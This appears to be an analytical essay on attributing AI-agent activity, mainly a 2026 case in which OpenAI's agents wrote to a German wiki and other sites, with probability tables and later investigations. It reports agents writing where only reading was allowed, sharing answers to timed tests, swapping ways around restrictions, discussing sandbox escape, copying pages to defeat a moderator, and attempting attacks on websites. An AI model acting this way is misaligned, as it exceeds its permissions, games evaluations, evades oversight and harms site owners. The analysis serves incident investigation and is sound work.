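| Writes the post and sets the time | Publishes it | The person's views |
| Chooses the topic and attitude | Writes the words | How the model carries out such a request |
| Asks for many drafts and picks one | Writes every draft | What the model can produce, but not how often |
| Describes a personality and leaves the agent running | Chooses the topic, words and time | How the model behaves with that description |

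Selecting which drafts to post is especially misleading because the model really did write every word. If one draft in 50 sounded menacing (an invented rate), a person who requested 200 drafts would have a 98% chance of getting at least one menacing draft. If they posted only that draft, readers would badly overestimate how often the model writes like this.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell from a public post alone whether an agent acted independently or on orders, because an operator could have privately instructed it to write the same post at the same time. They allow a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send instructions. Such a response is more likely to be the agent's own, but a slow response isn't evidence either way.

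The argument rules out certainty, but one explanation can still be much more likely than the other. Even the exception isn't conclusive, since an operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to respond angrily to any news about a certain company. The agent would have chosen the words within seconds, but the anger would have come from the operator's instruction. For the same reason, evidence that a machine posted something doesn't show that the agent acted independently. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) studied three Moltbook agents with machine signatures that Lewis considers incompatible with a human puppeteer. Such signatures can rule out a person typing each post, but a person may still have written the agent's standing instructions.

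Li's best-known finding, that people were behind Moltbook's viral stories, needs the same caution. Li traced six themes to the first accounts that posted about them and could classify four of those accounts by timing. Three were irregular, one was undecided and none was autonomous. But only 15.3% of the accounts Li classified overall were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

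One of the six themes, agents' frequent references to "my human," had a simpler explanation than owners requesting the phrase or agents inventing it. The phrase echoed Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

A person can also prompt an agent that belongs to somebody else. Jameson O'Reilly, one of the researchers who found the database flaw, tricked xAI's Grok into signing up for a Moltbook account, according to Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. O'Reilly wasn't imitating Grok, since Grok itself signed up, but it did so because he prompted it.

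Readers could answer most of these questions if they had the operator's instructions and drafts. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that a platform could resolve part of the uncertainty by disclosing its agents' system prompts. An operator could still send further instructions privately, so readers would see the agent's initial instructions but not all the later ones.

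## Combining the evidence: the agents on a German wiki in 2026

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They attributed about 18,000 posts, most of them on a German programmers' wiki called DSEWiki, to agents that OpenAI was running internally. They had the posts and the wiki's server logs but none of OpenAI's records, and no single piece of their evidence was conclusive on its own. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several sites. This is therefore a rare case in which an outside attribution can be checked against the developer's answer.

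### How the researchers found the posts

Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and that Byrd is a quantitative trader who turned to AI research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the group began searching the internet for other agents acting without permission. Willison explains that the group asked Moonshot's model Kimi K3 where agents might be able to leave messages, then used a script to explore its suggestions. These included old wikis, and in late August the search led to DSEWiki.

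The wiki had been almost abandoned before the agents arrived. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade and roughly 17,000 from the agents. A moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. They published the data with their report so that anyone could check their interpretation.

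*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their best guess, which was that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task of looking things up on the web. The agents were only supposed to read pages, but they found a way to write on the wiki and used it to ask each other for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

Anyone who searches places where agents could leave messages will probably find some eventually, and they could belong to any company, so the discovery alone did not show that these agents were OpenAI's. The researchers also began with OpenAI in mind because of the Hugging Face attack, so they may have been too quick to read ambiguous evidence as pointing to OpenAI. The case against OpenAI therefore had to come from the posts and the logs.

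### The dates

Willison and Mowshowitz give the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and start making backup copies |
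| 21–22 June | Visitors arrive from addresses registered to OpenAI |
| 22 June | The agents' activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make one last burst of edits, on a different topic |

In the busiest week, the agents made 650 times as many edits as the site had received in the previous ten years.

The dates are evidence against a copycat. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, after the last of these edits, so news of the attack could not have inspired them. A prankster would also have had to post thousands of messages on a site that hardly anyone read, then wait two months for somebody to find them.

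That leaves four possible explanations. The posts could have come from OpenAI's internal agents, agents that customers ran on OpenAI's products or models, another operator's agents running on another company's model, or people pretending to be agents. "Customers" here includes outside companies and universities that test OpenAI's models.

### More than 3,700 names

The agents signed their posts with more than 3,700 names, an average of about five posts per name. Roughly half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26.

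Models that name the wrong maker often name OpenAI, so another company's agents might have called themselves OpenAI's by mistake. A customer's agent running on a GPT model would have had good reason to mention OpenAI. The word "researcher" fits an internal agent somewhat better, but a customer could have told an agent it was a researcher.

A person who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would certainly have used the company's name, but probably more consistently. Half of the names didn't suggest OpenAI at all. A hoaxer would therefore be about as likely as an internal agent to choose these names.

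The roughly 1,850 OpenAI-like names should not count as 1,850 separate pieces of evidence. The agents read each other's posts, so later agents could have copied the naming style from earlier ones. One line in a shared system prompt could also have produced all the names.

The number of names is stronger evidence against a hoax than the names themselves. According to Seetharaman and Satter, the researchers recognised the activity as automated from its speed and intense focus on technical questions. A person could easily write a script that invents 3,700 names, but a simple script could not produce the thousands of posts under those names, which include requests for particular answers, the answers themselves and reactions to a moderator.

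Thousands of short-lived names also fit a large test or training run, in which agents work in many separate, short sessions and choose a name in each. Any company that trains agents could have produced that pattern.

### The cloud addresses

The wiki's public server logs gave the researchers evidence that outsiders seldom have. About 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

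Microsoft rents Azure machines to many other customers, so this narrows the list of possible operators only modestly. If a quarter of unrelated operators would have used Azure for such work (an invented figure), the finding would be about four times as likely from an operator certain to use Azure as from an unrelated one.

The Azure addresses are also slight evidence that the edits didn't come from OpenAI's customers. When Fayolle and colleagues tested ChatGPT agent in early 2026, its traffic always came through Cloudflare's network, so the edits don't appear to come from people using that product. Customers could still have built their own agents on OpenAI's models and run them on Azure.

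The other 1.5% is about 255 edits. Larsen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, lists other cloud companies among the networks that the agents used, so the agents may have made many of these edits too. Somebody else could have made a few of them without affecting the attribution of the rest.

In June, the wiki logged 380,901 requests from addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User, an average of nearly nine a minute. These requests very probably came from OpenAI's machines.

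There were about 22 requests for every known edit, so at least 95% of the requests must have been for something other than editing, presumably reading. If the agents had belonged to an unrelated operator, or had been a hoax, there would have to be a separate reason why OpenAI's machines were sending requests to a neglected German wiki nine times a minute. A hoaxer could have asked ChatGPT to open some of the pages, but is unlikely to have done so 380,901 times.

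However, the same requests are slightly misleading about whether the agents were internal or customers'. OpenAI documents ChatGPT-User as a client that acts for its users, so a visit from one of its addresses would normally suggest a customer. The internal agents may have fetched pages through the same service that customers use, which would explain the addresses, but outsiders could not confirm this.

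### Visits from OpenAI and the sudden stop

On 21 and 22 June, visitors came to the wiki from addresses listed in the public registry as OpenAI's. The Azure addresses, by contrast, required guessing who had rented the machine. The researchers believed the visitors were OpenAI employees. Seetharaman and Satter add that the researchers found repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode.

OpenAI's staff could have visited the wiki even if the agents weren't OpenAI's. For example, if the moderator had complained about users called OpenAIResearcher, somebody at OpenAI would probably have looked at the site. But the visits are more likely if OpenAI had found traces of the wiki in its own systems, because few people would have come across it by chance.

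The agents stopped a day after the visits began. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers took this as evidence that employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down.

If someone else ran the agents, and they were equally likely to stop on any of the 30 days from 24 May to 22 June, the chance of their stopping on the day of the first visit or the day after would be 2 in 30, or about 7%. If OpenAI ran them and its staff had just found out what they were doing, the chance might be two in three. On these rough figures, the observed stop would be ten times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's.

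This calculation somewhat overstates the coincidence. The visits came at the end of by far the busiest week, when people were most likely to notice the agents and act against them. The moderator could have complained to OpenAI and found an effective way to block the agents in the same few days, which would explain both the visits and the stop. However, the moderator's earlier deletions had not worked, and the agents had responded by copying pages.

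No explanation easily accounts for the burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI ended the activity on 22 June, it apparently did not prevent agents from returning nine days later. The later edits were about a different topic, so OpenAI may have stopped one set of tasks without fixing the underlying problem.

The visits and the stop are much less useful for telling internal agents from customers' agents. OpenAI could have investigated a customer's agents on the wiki and suspended the account, which would have ended the activity just as suddenly.

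### Conduct and tasks

Some posts described possible ways to attack the wiki and to pose as its moderators, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The researchers also found efforts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that these efforts amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

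Safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked at least some of this conduct, especially over six weeks and thousands of sessions. Developers sometimes run internal agents before adding those safeguards, or with some switched off. The conduct is therefore more likely to have come from internal agents than from customers' agents. It does not help determine whether OpenAI or another operator was responsible, because anyone can run an open model without such safeguards.

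The weight this deserves depends on how often the safeguards fail, which outsiders could not measure. A customer who builds an agent on OpenAI's programming interface may also face fewer checks than a ChatGPT user.

The agents' tasks support the same conclusion. According to Larsen's summary, the agents shared answers, tried to work out which questions would come next, and posted regular signals to discover when they would be terminated. This behavior makes sense in a large timed test, but not in an everyday task such as comparing hotel prices. OpenAI regularly runs such tests, though a university or company testing OpenAI's models might run one too.

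### Multiplying the evidence

An investigator can combine the evidence by estimating how much more likely each item is if the agents were internal than if each rival explanation were true. The illustrative ratios below follow the reasoning above, but nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Internal v. customers' agents | Internal v. another operator's agents | Internal v. human hoaxers |
|---|---|---|---|
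| Names such as OpenAIResearcher | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| More than 3,700 names | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 98.5% of edits from Azure | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 380,901 requests from ChatGPT-User addresses | ½ | 20 | 20 |
| Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop a day after the visits began | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Conduct that public safeguards would probably block | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Product** | **64** | **20,000** | **40,000** |

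A ratio of 1 means that the item doesn't favor either explanation. The ½ means that requests from ChatGPT-User addresses are half as likely if the agent was internal as if it was a customer's.

The calculation also needs a starting probability for each explanation. On most websites, customers' agents and unrelated bots far outnumber a developer's internal agents. But the activity on the wiki was unusual, and in August Redwood Research had published evidence that OpenAI's internal agents used an unsanctioned message board in a separate case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers thought a different model was behind the wiki posts, so the earlier case should raise the starting probability for internal agents only somewhat. A cautious investigator might begin with 10% for internal agents, 40% for customers' agents, 40%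 for another operator's agents and 10% for hoaxers.

Dividing each rival's starting chance by its product gives its remaining weight. The updated chance that the agents were internal is then:

10 / (10 + 40/64 + 40/20,000 + 10/40,000) = 94.1%

Customers' agents account for nearly all of the remaining 5.9%. The other two explanations have about a 0.02% chance between them.

### Merging the items that overlap

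Those figures overstate the certainty, because several rows partly repeat the same evidence. OpenAI uses Azure, so machines on its ChatGPT-User list may well be Azure machines. Once an investigator knows that OpenAI's machines were reading the wiki, learning that the edits came from a cloud that OpenAI uses adds little. The same set of prompts could have produced both the OpenAI-like names and the large number of names. A complaint from the moderator could have caused both the visits and the stop.

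A simple correction is to put overlapping items in one row and keep only the stronger ratio, which assumes that the weaker one adds nothing. When the rival is a customer, the two network items point in opposite directions, so their merged ratio in that comparison is 1.

| Evidence | Internal v. customers' agents | Internal v. another operator's agents | Internal v. human hoaxers |
|---|---|---|---|
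| Names and their number | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Azure and ChatGPT-User addresses | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Visits and stop | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Conduct | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Product** | **16** | **1,000** | **2,000** |

The chance that the agents were internal is now:

10 / (10 + 40/16 + 40/1,000 + 10/2,000) = 79.7%

| Explanation | Starting chance | All seven items counted separately | Overlapping items merged |
|---|---|---|---|
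| OpenAI's internal agents | 10% | 94.1% | 79.7% |
| Customers' agents | 40% | 5.9% | 19.9% |
| Another operator's agents | 40% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Human hoaxers | 10% | 0.002% | 0.04% |

Merging the rows hardly affects the conclusion that the agents were running on OpenAI's systems or models. The combined probability of the internal and customer explanations falls from 99.98% to 99.6%. But the probability that the agents belonged to customers more than triples.

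The distinction between internal and customers' agents depends heavily on one row, the one for conduct. If OpenAI's safeguards failed so often that customers' agents were as likely to behave this way as internal ones, the ratio for conduct would be 1 instead of 4, and the chance that the agents were internal would drop to about 50%.

The starting chances also affect the result. An investigator who thought the August evidence justified starting at 30% each for internal agents, customers' agents and another operator's agents would end up at 94%, even with the rows merged.

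Neither table includes the timed questions and shared answers. If this evidence were five times as likely to appear with internal agents as with customers' agents, it would raise the merged figure from 80% to about 95%. Part of that increase would be double counting, though, because this evidence comes from the same posts as the conduct, and a single unusual customer testing OpenAI's models could account for both.

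### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI did not confirm anything on the day the report came out. Its spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been able to review, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for access. After publication, the spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the report, according to AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reported that the spokesperson would not tell reporters whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned about them.

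A company's refusal to answer is weak evidence that the agents were its own. If it was sure they weren't, it would have had good reason to say so at once, but it would also have refused to answer if it was still checking.

The spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This remark was more revealing, because it is difficult to know that two episodes are unrelated without knowing something about both. But the spokesperson might have relied only on the dates and on what reporters had described, so the remark is far from an admission.

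The best evidence available that day came from inside the company. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Four people described resistance within OpenAI to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation but did not deny that the agents were its own.

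This testimony did not depend on the wiki's logs, and the insiders could know directly what the researchers had to infer. Reuters did not name the insiders, however, so readers couldn't judge them. If the testimony was ten times as likely under the internal-agent explanation as under any rival (another invented figure), it would raise the merged estimate from about 80% to 97.5%.

### What the acknowledgement confirmed

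On 5 September, OpenAI posted a statement on X about what it called the "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget printed the statement in full. OpenAI said it had considered the incident an example of misalignment (agents behaving in ways their developer did not intend) and that the incident resembled others it had already shared.

OpenAI's statement settled the main question of attribution. The plain reading is that OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, since it would hardly have called a customer's agents "our agents" or treated their conduct as a finding about its own models. OpenAI also confirmed that the agents had written to more than one site and that it had not intended them to.

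It left out much of what the researchers had described. OpenAI did not name DSEWiki, say how many posts its agents had made, or identify the model. It also didn't explain the visits in June or the sudden stop. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that the company had not immediately replied when asked what it knew and why it had waited to discuss the incident publicly.

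OpenAI also didn't say what the agents had been doing when they started posting. The researchers thought the agents were working on a web-lookup task. Willison described them as models in training, while Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI's statement refers generally to misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment, but doesn't place the wiki incident in any of these stages.

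Several news reports went further than OpenAI's statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* put the acknowledgement alongside the researchers' figure of roughly 18,000 posts, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had confirmed the number. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents wrote to several sites also doesn't confirm that they wrote every post on those sites, so an outsider could have added some of the messages on DSEWiki.

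The European Commission provided some independent support for attributing the agents to OpenAI. According to Nolan, it confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. A company would have little reason to file such a report about another operator's agents. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six case reports, but none of the six that ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes is the wiki incident.

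### Which inferences were sound on 4 September

The researchers had very good evidence that most of the posts came from agents. The speed of posting, the number of names and the relevance of the replies made a human hoax implausible, and the posts were older than the news stories that might have inspired one.

They also had good grounds for connecting the agents to OpenAI. The most important evidence was the 380,901 requests from OpenAI's published addresses, supported by the visits from OpenAI's own network. Without those two items, the case would have rested mainly on names and a cloud service that anyone could have used. Without the network evidence, the visits and the stop, the merged table would favor internal agents over another operator's agents by only five to one. That would only slightly outweigh starting odds of four to one in favor of another operator's agents.

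The researchers' conclusion that the agents were internal was reasonable but less secure. Ars Technica reports that they described the link to OpenAI as an educated guess. That was perhaps too modest for the general link, but about right for the claim that OpenAI itself was running the agents. The evidence in the report justified 80% or 90% confidence in that claim, and the insiders' testimony supported greater confidence. OpenAI's acknowledgement shows that the conclusion was correct, but it does not make the evidence the researchers had on 4 September any stronger.

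Von Arx thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted its agents to write on the open internet or coordinate with each other. This inference was also sound, because the agents had discussed how to get around their restrictions and hide what they were doing, which they would hardly have needed to do if OpenAI had told them to use the wiki. OpenAI's description of the incident as misalignment is consistent with that inference.

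The claim that OpenAI knew about the agents in June is harder to assess. Visits from its network were followed by a sudden stop, so somebody at the company had probably noticed. But the insiders said only that officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before 4 September, which was nearly eleven weeks after 21 June. An engineer could have found the wiki in June and ended the task without senior officials hearing about it until later.

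Von Arx went further and doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. The attack took place from 9 to 13 July, so OpenAI would have had less than three weeks after the June visits to understand what its agents had done, announce it and change its tests. Disclosure might have prompted better precautions in that time, but the wiki's logs can't show whether it would have.

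## Linking activity on other sites to the same operator

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident, it said its agents had written to "several internet sites" but did not name them. Outsiders looking for the other sites could now work from thousands of posts by a known operator, which the first researchers did not have. An investigator can compare activity on a new site with those posts and, if the match is good enough, attribute it to OpenAI without repeating the whole investigation.

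### From the confirmed case to a new site

The search has four steps.

1. The investigator lists traits of the confirmed case that other agents would be unlikely to share, such as long strings of data, odd names and the exact questions that the agents were trying to answer.
2. They search other sites for those strings and names.
3. When something turns up, they check whether the agents there were working on the same questions and whether the dates overlap.
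4. They look for support that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote, such as internet addresses or server logs.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September 2026, describes investigators who relied mostly on the first three steps. Many searched for strings or usernames from the German wiki DSEWiki, or for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some also traced activity to addresses on Microsoft Azure.

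The DSEWiki posts have some unusually specific traits. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents usually faced five questions, labelled R1 to R5, and sometimes had only 65 seconds to answer one of the later ones. Their names often included a date, apparently because the task gave each agent a different, randomly chosen date. An investigator who saw the name OAIResearchMar26 and searched only March's records would therefore be searching the wrong month. If agents on another site signed their June posts with dates from other months, they would share this unusual habit with the DSEWiki agents.

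A good test for the fourth step is to look for a sequence seen in the wiki's log. Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, requests for the same page usually arrived from the addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User. The same sequence on another site would be much stronger evidence than Azure addresses alone, because it would connect the edits with machines that OpenAI says are its own.

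A wide search also produces coincidences. Suppose a certain name appears by chance on one wiki in 10,000. A search of 50,000 wikis would turn up about five that had nothing to do with OpenAI. If the investigator also looked for a question that appears by chance on one wiki in 1,000, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.005. (Both rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the coincidences are independent.)

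### Chance, copying and shared models

Two sites can share a trait by chance or because somebody copied it. Unrelated agents can also behave alike because they run on the same model or are taking the same test. This table ranks the common kinds of match, strongest first.

| Match with the confirmed case | By chance | By copying | From a shared model or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, random-looking string | Almost never | Easy once the string is public | Rare |
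| An obscure question from an unpublished test | Rare | Easy once the question is public | Rare outside the company that owns the test |
| An unusual name | Rare | Easy once the name is public | Possible |
| An obscure question from a public test | Rare | Easy | Common |
| Activity in the same weeks | Common | Hard to fake in reliable records | Common |
| The same kind of site or tactic | Common | Easy | Common |

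Copying is much less of a concern for activity that reliable records date to before 4 September. The wiki researchers also couldn't find the agents' questions in any public test. The same question on another site in June is therefore good evidence of a connection.

Similar tactics are poor evidence of a shared operator because different companies' models can use the same ones. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, includes an October case in which models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around website restrictions while taking public tests. In two other October cases, agents used public web services in ways that resembled the activity linked to OpenAI, but the volunteers who wrote up the cases listed the model and the operator as unknown.

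### The search after the wiki report

Reuters reviewed six sets of findings within five days of the wiki report. Investigators had posted three of them on social media and shared the other three privately. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed sites, but they gave different totals.

| Who counted | Sites | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Von Arx's group, which found DSEWiki | 23 | Credible finds on sites not reported before |
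| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 | Undisclosed sites used between May and July |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | At least 10 | Sites where agents had left information |

Swarmchasers is a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Axios reported the group's figure, and also reported that the wiki researchers had added ten previously undisclosed sites to their own report.

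Most of the findings Reuters reviewed included the same core group of wikis, text storage sites and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The less prominent sites included two Polish tech workers' personal websites and a 20-year-old hobby site about text editing software. Reuters could not verify every claim. The agreement on "more than ten" is also weaker evidence than six separate investigations would normally provide, because many of the investigators started from the same DSEWiki data. If a name in that data was a poor clue, it could have misled several of them.

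Some of the matches were good. Nolan described text-sharing sites where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working on an Iowa cancer statistics task. A long conversation about an obscure task gives an investigator much more to compare with the wiki than three short posts and one familiar name.

The totals differ partly because the investigators had different standards. A "credible" find presumably has to meet a higher standard than a "likely" one. They may also have counted sites differently. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, which could count as six sites or one service. The search was also still going on, so a total from Monday could be out of date by Wednesday.

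Message counts have similar problems. The researchers reported about 18,000 posts, and about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki, while TechSpot counted 14,666 edits under 3,103 names in the researchers' published dataset. Sites also keep different records. DSEWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, but Fractal, another wiki the agents used, saves only those longer than 100. If a moderator deleted an 80-character message, it would therefore survive in DSEWiki's history but might disappear from Fractal's.

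None of these totals is a count of sites confirmed as OpenAI's. According to Axios, most of Swarmchasers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, and nobody had traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI didn't directly answer Reuters' questions about how many sites its agents had used.

### Wikimedia's investigation

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, was better placed than the volunteers because it could examine its own servers. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (5 October 2026) confirms in general terms that OpenAI's agents had been active on the foundation's platforms, but is worded more cautiously about the individual findings.

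| Finding | How firmly Wikimedia attributed it to OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to wikis, nearly all in test areas | "we believe" | General readers did not see them |
| A few edits to a citation tool's settings | "we believe" | Wikimedia called them "potentially malicious" |
| Attempts to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool | "we believe" | Unsuccessful |
| Notes that other agents wrote in Etherpad | "likely" | No apparent coordination |
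| Millions of automated requests and page visits | "we believe" | The traffic "may have contributed" to an outage |

Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate. It doesn't explain in its summary of findings how it recognised OpenAI's agents, which makes the difference between "we believe" and "likely" hard to interpret. Wikimedia did publish a list of the edits, as Greig (2026) noted in *Wikimedia Foundation*, so other investigators can compare them with the posts on DSEWiki.

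Like the search that found DSEWiki, the investigation focused on OpenAI from the start, which may have made staff too quick to blame OpenAI for ambiguous traffic. The findings are also weak evidence of how many other companies' agents were doing the same things.

The Wikidata Query Service answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. Linking its outage to OpenAI's agents requires evidence that the heavy traffic came from them and that this traffic helped to cause the failure. The incident record that Greig cites is dated 13 May, two days after the wiki agents' first known test edits elsewhere. The timing makes a connection possible, but a busy public service can fail for many reasons. Data on how much of the load came from those agents in the hours before the failure would be stronger evidence.

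Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reported that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption, whereas Wikimedia had said only that they "may have contributed". An investigator who relied on the article would start with a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

OpenAI told Khaleej Times that it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. In that reply, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed the individual findings. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI had not verified that its agents contributed to the outage.

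### Transluce's grounds for naming OpenAI

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues at Transluce examined urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes reports on those addresses. They found tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from autonomous agents, including attempted attacks on three providers of public data in May and June.

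Cable and colleagues directly linked activity targeting the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the DSEWiki agents, because the targets, tactics and timing were the same. They did not directly link the activity targeting a University of New Mexico library, although agents had probed it only two days before Data USA.

The Australian link is particularly good because the activity on the two sites matches in its obscure task, specific source and date, and it predates the publicity. Agents probed the institute's site on 20 and 21 June, and on 21 June an agent on DSEWiki called ResearchHelperY asked for precise prescription figures from the same institute. On the day Transluce published its report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Transluce thought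 the two incidents probably overlapped.

The wider activity on the scanning service also collapsed on the same day as the activity on DSEWiki. Thousands of unrelated agents might be active in the same month, but they would have no obvious reason to stop together. Some similar requests continued until 16 September, so the shared stop does not account for everything in the dataset.

Transluce traced the agents' use of the service back to at least 6 March. It also found simpler requests, made in November 2025, for data from some of the same sources. It was less sure that these came from the same agents and marked them as weaker evidence.

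A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. Over 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of the tagged requests, 99.6% asked for a combination of data that would help answer one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research skills.

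The question is good evidence that the tagged requests had a common purpose, but poor evidence of who made them, because Google publishes the test and any company could have been running it. The tag points to OpenAI, but it is only a name that an agent or a person chose, and roughly 95% of the requests didn't carry it. Attributing the rest depends on their sharing a target, date and apparent task with the tagged ones.

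The second report also covers 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Their tactics resembled those in activity that Transluce had already attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these requests to the company. That caution was justified because agents from several companies use similar tactics.

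### Asymmetric Security's 55 websites

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, investigated for 48 hours using only public data. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the company found 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

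The company named OpenAI because it started from activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) then connected the new records to that activity by their tasks and methods. They reproduced a DSEWiki message from ResearchHelperY that ties the Australian health research to a confirmed case. The Mayo Clinic and the other targets each need their own link, because the message doesn't tie them to a confirmed case.

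Smalley noted that no outside experts had confirmed the findings and that the company had given little detail about how it reached them. The total of 55 is therefore best treated as a count of leads of varying strength. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks" using public information. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, OpenAI also said it was notifying organisations when it identified a potential impact on their systems. These replies suggest that OpenAI accepted some of the activity as its own, but they don't confirm the list.

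### How a chain of matches weakens

Each new find gives investigators more names and tactics to search for, and they may be tempted to compare the next site with the latest find. They can then attribute sites to the operator that have little in common with the original evidence.

Suppose an investigator links a chess wiki to DSEWiki because agents on both used the same odd name and worked on the same question. The investigator then links a text-sharing site to the chess wiki only because agents there worked on that question too, and links a link shortener to the text-sharing site because agents used both in the same week and in the same way. The link shortener ends up on a list of sites linked to OpenAI, although it shares no distinctive trait with DSEWiki.

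If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

Five such links would leave only a 33% chance. The investigator may not notice the decline, because each comparison looks fairly reliable on its own.

The links may not be independent. If all three rest on the same assumption, they could be right or wrong together, and the chance that the whole chain holds could be as high as 80%. If they tend to fail in different cases, it could be as low as 40%. The link shortener's visitors might also be OpenAI's agents even if one of the links is wrong, so 51% is the strength of this argument for naming OpenAI, not the full probability that OpenAI was responsible.

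A wrong link can also lead to more wrong links. If the text-sharing site really belonged to another company's agents, their names would go on the search list and turn up more of that company's sites, each of which would seem to confirm the pattern.

Investigators can avoid this problem by comparing every new site directly with DSEWiki or another case that the developer has confirmed. If a direct match is 80% reliable, the chance that the new site has the same operator is 80%, no matter how many other sites investigators have found. A site that matches only an unconfirmed one can stay on a separate list until better evidence appears. Transluce similarly separated its higher-confidence evidence from its moderate-confidence evidence, so that readers could discard the weaker cases and keep the stronger ones.

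### Public services and missing records

When an agent reaches a website through a public service, the website's log shows the service's address instead of the agent's, so the owner can't check whether the request came from Azure or from one of OpenAI's published ranges. The service may know who sent the request, but its public report might show only the page and the time. Investigators then have to rely on the task, the wording and the dates, which are easier to misread than an address.

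Public records are also incomplete, which makes a lack of evidence for a successful attack much less reassuring. Transluce saw no sign that the attempted attacks in its first report had succeeded, but couldn't rule out successful attacks that the service had kept private or that agents had made by another route. Majid and colleagues found that some records were erased or inaccessible, and they could not use public information alone to rule out access to sensitive data.

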